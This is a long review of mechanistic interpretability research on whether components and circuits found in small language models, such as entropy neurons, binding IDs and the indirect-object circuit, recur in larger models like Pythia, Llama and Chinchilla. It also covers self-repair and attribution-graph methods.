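To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time and measured the change in the model's loss, first normally and then with the denominator of the normalisation held fixed. Fixing the denominator made no difference for most neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating entropy neurons. The part it removed is the part that works through the normalisation.

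Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, the share of the effect that goes through the normalisation is about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Size is a poor explanation, because the smallest and largest models have similar shares and the exceptions lie in between. The researchers suspect differences in training, possibly in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network while it trains. When they compared two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had more directions with very little effect on the scores. This makes dropout a plausible cause, but they did not show that it produces more entropy neurons.

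Entropy neurons also seem to do similar work in the smaller and larger models. In GPT-2 small, induction heads make the model very confident of the next token when a text repeats itself. They also increase the activity of one entropy neuron, which reduces that confidence. Blocking this increase in activity lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% on artificially repeated text and by up to 20% on natural repetitions. In Llama 2, ablating the strongest entropy neuron made the model's correct predictions slightly better and its wrong ones worse, as one would expect if the neuron works as a hedge against confident mistakes.

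### Recall of facts

For facts, the "small" model was already fairly big. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing:

1. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save all the activations.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
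3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

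Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has memorised about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this with an editing method, ROME, which treats one matrix in an MLP as a lookup table and changes a single entry, for instance so that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, though those edits often failed on paraphrases. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

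Causal tracing gave similar results in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where the averages led Meng and colleagues to edit layer 6 of 28. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a consistent result in a two-layer toy model, where tracing gives the first MLP a higher score than the second, though so few layers provide only weak evidence about depth.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that tracing shows which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared how strongly tracing located the fact at a layer with how well editing that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to just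 94.8%.

Tracing located many facts in layers 16 to 20 or in the first three, well outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. The edits still succeeded, and ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. Tracing was hardly more useful when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. It added at most about 3 percentage points to the explained variation in edit success, even in a version of the task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

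The evidence still supports the claim that early-to-middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject, have an important role in recalling a fact. ROME also works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. Hase and colleagues found that the stronger claim, that one can find a particular fact's layer and should edit the fact there, also fails in GPT-2 XL, the original model, so scale does not explain the failure. They caution that their conclusions might not apply above 6 billion parameters.

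### Binding identifiers

A model also has to handle facts that appear only in its prompt. If the prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by attaching a label, or binding ID, to both halves of each pair. The labels are vectors that the model adds to the residual stream. For pair number $k$, the activations for the person $e$ and the country $a$ are roughly

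$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the person and the country themselves and the two $b$ vectors are the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. The label does not depend on which people or countries are involved.

This makes a clear prediction. If one swaps the labels on the two countries, the model should answer as if Alice lived in Thailand. If one swaps the labels on the people as well, the two changes should cancel out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples, and tested this in the 30-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA. The table gives its accuracy according to the original prompt:

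| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

The labels also carry over between tasks. Using three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in the capitals task and inserted labels from a task about coloured shapes. The model got 71% right, compared with 33% for guessing and 88% when they put back labels from the capitals task itself.

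They report binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and say that only the larger models had them. The swaps also worked more reliably as model size increased. Here the larger models have the cleaner mechanism, which is the reverse of the usual worry about scale. However, the test requires a model that can answer the questions, and a small model without binding IDs may use some other method or may just be bad at the task. In either case, a researcher who studied only the smallest models would not have found the mechanism.

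Even large models don't use binding IDs for everything. On a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model linked each answer directly to its letter, with no separate label. Their main experiments used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, found that retrieving an item by its place in the order works well near the beginning and end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement this method with two others, one using the word bound to the answer and the other using a direct pointer to the answer. Since binding IDs number the pairs in order, they are probably only part of how large models handle longer lists. This limit depends on the length of the prompt, so a test with more pairs could have revealed it in the original models.

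### What the recurring components have in common

Components may recur when they do something simple that is useful in a great deal of text. Numbered lists, repeated phrases, named people and places, and sentences about several people are all common, and a model of any size lowers its loss by handling them well. The mechanisms are also easy to describe: move one step along a sequence, shrink all the scores, look up a subject, match a label. None of these papers tests this conjecture, but researchers could use Pythia's public training data to check whether components for more frequent patterns appear more consistently across models.

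The exceptions suggest that a component's usefulness doesn't guarantee that it will appear in models of every size. GPT-2 large was presumably trained on as many numbered lists as GPT-2 small, but it has no successor head. Binding is useful to small models too, but they don't seem to acquire the same mechanism for it as larger models. There is also a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a component if it does one describable thing. A large model could contain all of these components and still do most of its computation in ways nobody has described.

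## Does the circuit for indirect objects found in GPT-2 small appear in larger models?

Findings about circuits are harder to transfer to larger models than findings about single components, because the parts must exist in the larger model and also work together in the same way. The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers have found largely the same circuit in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the attention heads differ in position and sometimes in effect. There is much less evidence for models larger than these. Even GPT-2 small correctly completes some sentences that the usual description of its circuit implies it should get wrong.

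### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe a simple algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They measured success by the logit difference,

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

where a logit is the model's score for a token. Anything that raises both names equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between them. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

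To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only one destination, such as the final scores or the part of a later head that determines where it attends. If the logit difference fell, the connection mattered. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

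| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by using those marks |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
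| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise Mary's score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads mostly receive the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on other sentences. When the names in those sentences were in different positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When only the repeated name was different, it fell by less than 8% as much. So the induction heads here pass on the position of the earlier "John" rather than predict the token that followed it.

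Even in GPT-2 small, the circuit's 26 heads are an incomplete account of how the model does the task. With the other heads removed and all the MLPs left in place, the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference, but the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first. The circuit failed a stricter test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the logit differences. For some sets of heads, which they found by a targeted search, the two differed by as much as 3.09.

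### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small. They found that a few heads affect the output directly, as in the smaller model, but some of these heads attend to neither name, which suggested "more complex behavior".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, then repeated the whole analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the steps of the original circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 pass that information on, and name movers in layers 14 to 19 copy the other name. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in all 1,000 test sentences.

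The circuits in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ mainly in their negative heads. GPT-2 small has two, which lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from making very confident wrong predictions. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, which attends to the second "John" and helps by lowering the score of "John", the wrong answer. This head contributes more to the logit difference than any other, and it depends on mostly different earlier heads than the name movers do.

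Merullo and colleagues chose GPT-2 medium because they wanted to test whether the circuit also serves a second task, which GPT-2 small does badly. A typical prompt gives one worked example, then a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

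Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuit for the colour task. Of the 32 most important heads across this circuit and the IOI circuit, 25 were in both. The main difference is that the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads in place of inhibition heads. The content gatherer heads attend to the word "pencil" in the question and direct the name movers towards the right colour, while inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong name. Not all tasks overlap this much. When they traced circuits for choosing a plausible end year for a war and for naming capital cities, at most a quarter of the components in either circuit were also in the IOI circuit.

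The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not rule out the wrong ones. If the account of the IOI circuit was right, making these heads attend to the wrong colours should improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

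The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours, so this is not a practical repair. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help, and doing this alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone gave 81.5%, which is more informative because these heads work mainly by changing what the name movers attend to. After the intervention, the name movers did attend less to the wrong colours. An account based on a small model correctly predicted the effect of an experiment on a larger model and a different task, which is better evidence of transfer than a resemblance between circuit diagrams.

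Merullo and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, but only at the last step of the circuit. Name movers still appear among the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, but the IOI and colour tasks share fewer heads as the models get larger. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI are also among the ten most important for the colour task. In GPT-2 XL, none are. Some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behave as name movers on the colour task, but they are no longer among the most important heads for it. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so finding the heads for one task is less useful for predicting which heads matter for another.

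### The circuit in Pythia models

GPT-2 medium is still small, and it has the same developer and design as GPT-2 small. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuit in another model family, Pythia, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tracked it through 300 billion tokens of training.

To save compute, they used an automated method that estimates from gradients how much the model's performance would drop if each connection carried the wrong information. They then added connections to the circuit, starting with those with the largest estimated effect, until it reached at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for IOI and three other tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing a year later than a given one, and making a verb agree with its subject.

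An automated search produces a list of connections but no algorithm. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues therefore went back to path patching, sorted the heads into classes, and measured how much of each step the known classes account for:

1. the share of all heads' direct effect on the output that comes from name movers and copy suppression heads (described below);
2. the share of the effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads;
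3. the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

They computed these shares for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, because the 70-million-parameter model never learns the task. The first share was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, all three stayed fairly steady for the rest of training.

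The individual heads performing each function were less stable during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model performed the task as well as before. The circuits' components changed less in the larger models.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is consistent across scale. The shares broadly support this, but a share just above 50% means that nearly half of the effect comes from heads outside the known classes. The test for the third step is also lenient. A head passes if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average, although the researchers also inspected the attention patterns by eye. A larger model could pass all three tests and still have important steps that GPT-2 small lacks.

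### Differences that size does not explain

A copy suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model already predicts as the next word, and lowers that word's score. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are heads of this kind, and they hurt performance on indirect object identification (IOI). In the Pythia models, copy suppression heads improve performance. Both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

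The negative head in GPT-2 medium has a similar effect. Merullo and colleagues suggest that scale might be the reason, since the two kinds of mover head in the larger model can attend to different things. This explanation is less likely given that copy suppression heads already help in Pythia-160M, which is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small is the exception among the models in which researchers have traced the full circuit, probably for some reason other than its size.

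Duplicate-token heads also vary between models. Pythia-160M does the task without them and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia models have them. If researchers had started with Pythia-160M and then studied GPT-2 medium, they might have reported that duplicate-token heads appear with scale.

Circuit size is a better candidate for a real effect of scale. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have more components in their circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for pronouns. They report that in larger models several heads share a role, and heads do not become more specialised. But this range includes only six Pythia sizes, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only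 the correlation for the year task does. The IOI figure also includes the 70-million-parameter model, which has the smallest circuit but cannot do the task. The trend is plausible, since larger models have more heads to share the work, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlations suggest.

### Sentences on which the described algorithm should fail

All of these comparisons take the description of GPT-2 small's algorithm as the standard, but that description has a problem. The algorithm it describes discards every repeated name, so it has nothing left to output when both names occur twice, as they do if "Mary was happy" comes between the two halves of the original example. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made many more mistakes on similar sentences but still preferred the right name about 77% of the time.

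Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it does this. They compared the whole model with the isolated 26-head circuit on 200 sentences of each kind. These are the logit differences:

| Sentences | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, as in the original task | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
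| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On sentences that repeat both names, the circuit does much better than the full model. The difference comes from the way researchers test circuits, rather than from impressive generalisation. To run a circuit alone, they disable every connection outside it. The original sentences contained no second "Mary", so the circuit includes connections that detect a second "John" but none that detect a second "Mary". It can therefore suppress only "John", which leads it to the right answer. In the full model, some of the same heads respond about equally to both repetitions, which makes the model less sure of the answer.

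Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the harder sentences. These circuits use the same 26 heads in the same roles, but add 10 connections to the original 110 when "Mary" occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. They reach about 77% of the model's logit difference. So although the heads are the same, "discard any name that occurs twice" does not adequately describe what they do together.

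How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the whole model. The logit difference also depends on word order. It is about 2.8 when the sentence mentions Mary before John, and 1.2 when John comes first. One of the previous-token heads favours whichever name comes first, which may explain part of this.

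GPT-2 small mostly succeeds on these sentences too, so a large model's success on them does not show that it uses a better algorithm.

### Models of 7 billion parameters and more

Tigges and colleagues name two limits on their conclusions. They studied simple tasks that small models can do, and harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. They also studied only one model family, Pythia, whose members share an architecture and training setup. Because of the cost, they did not look for circuits in the two largest Pythia models, which have 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

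The algorithm a model learns may depend on its capacity, since a very small model solves IOI differently from GPT-2 small. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a toy model with one layer and two heads can solve a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. It adds the outputs of the two heads together, without the chain of steps in GPT-2 small. This model was trained only on IOI, so it is a poor guide to large language models. But it shows that the task can be solved without name movers that depend on inhibition heads, so the agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia was not inevitable.

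Work on larger models has mostly addressed other questions about the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, include IOI in a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits in models up to Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit can score well on the benchmark whether or not its heads fall into the classes that Wang and colleagues described. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to about 7 billion parameters to measure how many heads the task depends on, but did not sort them into classes.

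When Mueller and colleagues let each model in the benchmark produce its most probable continuation, GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama only 71%. Llama probably scored lower because it often continues with something else that fits, such as "his friend", rather than because it is worse at working out who receives the drink. Such continuations count as mistakes here but need not lower the logit difference between the two names. Whatever its cause, the low score is a drawback for a circuit study, which needs reliable performance. Mueller and colleagues also think that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models.

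### How much of the circuit transfers

Larger models mostly use the same types of component, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads are part of the circuit in every model from 160 million parameters up to that size in which researchers have traced its steps. Some models lack other components, such as duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M, but these exceptions are not related to model size.

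Name movers are at only roughly similar depths across the GPT-2 models, and their depth in GPT-2 small is a poor guide to other model families, even for a small model of the same shape. The name movers that Merullo and colleagues identified in the three larger GPT-2 models are between 58% and 81% of the way through the network, and those in GPT-2 small are slightly deeper, at 75% to 83%. But Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads just like GPT-2 small, had a name mover in layer 4 for part of its training.

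The general algorithm also appears in larger models. In both the GPT-2 and Pythia families, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to redirect attention, and a third group copies the remaining name. The strongest evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who used this account to predict the result of an intervention. It is less certain that the finer details carry over, partly because Nainani and colleagues found that the original description was too simple even for GPT-2 small, and partly because Tigges and colleagues could not assign a large part of the effects in Pythia to any known class of head.

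The known classes of heads still perform most of the final step in Pythia-2.8B, but individual heads may matter less as more of them share each role. The direction of a head's effect can also change. Copy suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small, but they do not in any Pythia model checked so far.

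## Can circuit analysis still give full explanations in models of tens of billions of parameters?

Researchers can run the standard tools of circuit analysis on models of this size, but they have not yet fully explained any behaviour in one. The clearest evidence comes from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers found a small set of components that accounted for most of a behaviour, but could only partly describe what those components compute. Size may not be the reason, because explanations of small models have similar gaps.

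### Why the Chinchilla study used multiple-choice questions

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose a task that Chinchilla can do and its smaller relatives cannot, which was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This benchmark has roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. They scored three models of the Chinchilla family, once by the letter of the chosen answer and once by its text. Guessing would give 25%.

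| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion model has some of the relevant knowledge, since it beats chance when scored on the text of the answers, but it can't use that knowledge to choose the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the word fragment "concent". The two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, and only the largest did better than chance.

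Nobody could have studied this behaviour in the smaller Chinchilla models, but it may not strictly require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network to learn. They also studied only how the model converts the correct answer into its letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

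### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, so there are 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs to search. Patching each one separately would take thousands of runs. Lieberum and colleagues instead started with direct effects, which they could compute for all the components at once. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the model's final scores are a sum of contributions, as long as the final normalisation is held fixed. If $f(p)$ is a component's output on prompt $p$, its contribution is

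$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the number by which the model divides the final vector to normalise it. They then subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D. A head that adds 2 to the score of A and nothing to the other letters has a net effect of 1.5 on A. A head that adds 2 to all four has no net effect, because it only helps the model answer with some letter.

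They averaged these effects over 128 prompts from six subjects on which Chinchilla does well. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter. They then ran the model on one question and patched in the outputs of all 45 components from a question with a different answer. The model mostly gave the second question's correct letter, so these components are enough to produce most of the performance.

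Some of the 32 heads are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. They depend on earlier "content gatherer" heads, which move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also use the name "content gatherer" for heads with a similar job in GPT-2 medium's colour task. At least two parts of this large-model circuit, the heads that gather content and the heads that copy the answer, therefore have counterparts in a model about 200 times smaller.

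Other heads in the set are harder to describe with a simple algorithm. Some attend mostly to one fixed letter regardless of which answer is right, and others attend about equally to all four. Most of the MLPs strongly promote only one or two letters. The model's general ability to answer with the right letter therefore seems to come partly from components that do not implement a general rule.

### What the correct letter heads look for

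Lieberum and colleagues then tried to find out how a correct letter head recognises the right letter. To decide where to attend, a head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token and a key vector $k$ for each token it could attend to. It gives more attention to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Lieberum and colleagues split each vector into its average over many prompts, $\bar{q}$ or $\bar{k}$, and its deviation from that average, $q'$ or $k'$. The dot product then has three parts:

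$$q \cdot k = q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'$$

The first part is the same for every answer letter, so it cannot affect which one the head selects. Of the other two, only the last carries much information about which letter is right. Compressing the deviations to three dimensions does not reduce performance on normal prompts. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query usually points towards the cluster for the right answer.

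The directions in this space partly represent position in a list ("first item", "second item" and so on) and are partly specific to the usual letters. If they represented only position, the same three dimensions should still work when the labels change. Removing the introductory sentence, or separating the answers with semicolons instead of line breaks, made no significant difference. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter, so they matched less strongly.

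When the answers were labelled 1 to 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. This result was less informative because Chinchilla did badly on these prompts, so there was little performance to explain.

The team also wrote the head as a short program that compares each item's number with the correct item's number and copies the matching label. They describe this program as right only to a first approximation. It does not show what the head would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, and a full explanation would be most useful for unusual inputs like this.

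### Would a small model have passed the same test?

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, suggested in a post about it that such accounts are "pretty messy at all scales." This made him slightly more optimistic about research on small models, because researchers can study the mess there much faster. Replying to a comment on the post, a member of the team gave a reason to expect mess at any size. If the second option in the training data is nearly always labelled B, a model gains nothing by distinguishing "the second option" from "the option labelled B", and it can use both.

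The evidence from small models mostly supports Nanda. The Chinchilla team described a mechanism they had found on ordinary prompts, but the description did not hold when they changed the prompts. Wang and colleagues' description of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had become the standard example of a successful explanation, but it also did not hold when Nainani and colleagues examined in detail how the circuit handles sentences that repeat both names. Gould and colleagues' account of successor heads has a similar gap, since the features that represent digits do not explain how the heads handle days or letters.

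That makes the failure with random letters poor evidence of a problem with scale, but it doesn't prove that explanations are equally incomplete at every size. Researchers have not run the random-letter test on the smaller Chinchilla models, and doing so would be pointless because those models can't do the task. A fair comparison would need one task that all the models can do and one score for how well an explanation predicts their behaviour on altered prompts.

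Size did make the work more laborious. Nanda calls adapting the software to Chinchilla "a massive infra pain" and says that searching for the circuit took many months of manual work. The team traced the last few steps in detail but did only preliminary work on earlier ones, whereas Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit back to the repeated name. A team with more time might trace the rest of Chinchilla's circuit, so the missing steps are not evidence that a complete account is impossible.

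### Self-repair

Some of the Chinchilla patching results were confusing, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected that later parts of the model were compensating for the patches. For instance, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the team patched them and let the change spread through the rest of the model. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an early example.

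McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed layer, in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for, and removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. The total effect of removing a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since removal also disrupts later layers that depend on it. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

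McGrath and colleagues found two ways the model compensated when a layer promoting its top answer was removed. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution to that answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout during training, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

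Removing a whole layer is drastic, and facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads and measured the results on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the first term is the change in the right token's score and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

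Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's score. Part of the self-repair comes from normalisation rather than backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

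Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the single most active neuron of this kind made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Attention heads can also cancel another head's output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing GPT-2 small's name movers to its two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

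Ablation understates a head's importance if a backup head takes over, because the original head does that job in normal use. But if a later neuron was already cancelling most of the head's output, then 0.3 is a fair measure of what the head adds to the final result, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it.

These results do not show that self-repair increases with scale. Rushing and Nanda found it in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B and report no trend with size. The 70% figure from Chinchilla is not comparable with their results because it comes from removing whole layers on selected prompts. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that self-repair does not seem to occur for induction heads and previous-token heads. If so, self-repair is unlikely to explain why removing induction heads while keeping the function vector heads has so little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models.

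Partial repair is a manageable problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest even if repair halves the effect that ablation measures. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Layers that undo each other's work

Cancellation also happens between whole layers, without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. For random vectors with 4,096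 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from the mean. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern. Size does not explain this well, because the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 has the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be responsible, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 use it after their attention and MLP layers, but they did not test this by training models with and without dropout.

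This weakens a common inference from direct effects. If one layer writes a feature and the next removes most of it, the first layer's output doesn't reliably indicate what reaches the end of the model. Studies of how layers cooperate in GPT-2 gave no reason to expect this problem.

### How attribution graphs work

The Chinchilla team worked with heads and whole MLPs, each of which may do many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a method that uses smaller units and automates more of the search. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

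The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the model's MLPs do instead of rewriting one set of activations. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

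where $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active each feature of layer $\ell'$ is, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ converts those activities into a contribution to layer $\ell$. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers then proceed as follows:

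1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, which gives a "replacement model".
2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns and normalisation factors into the replacement. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. On this one prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
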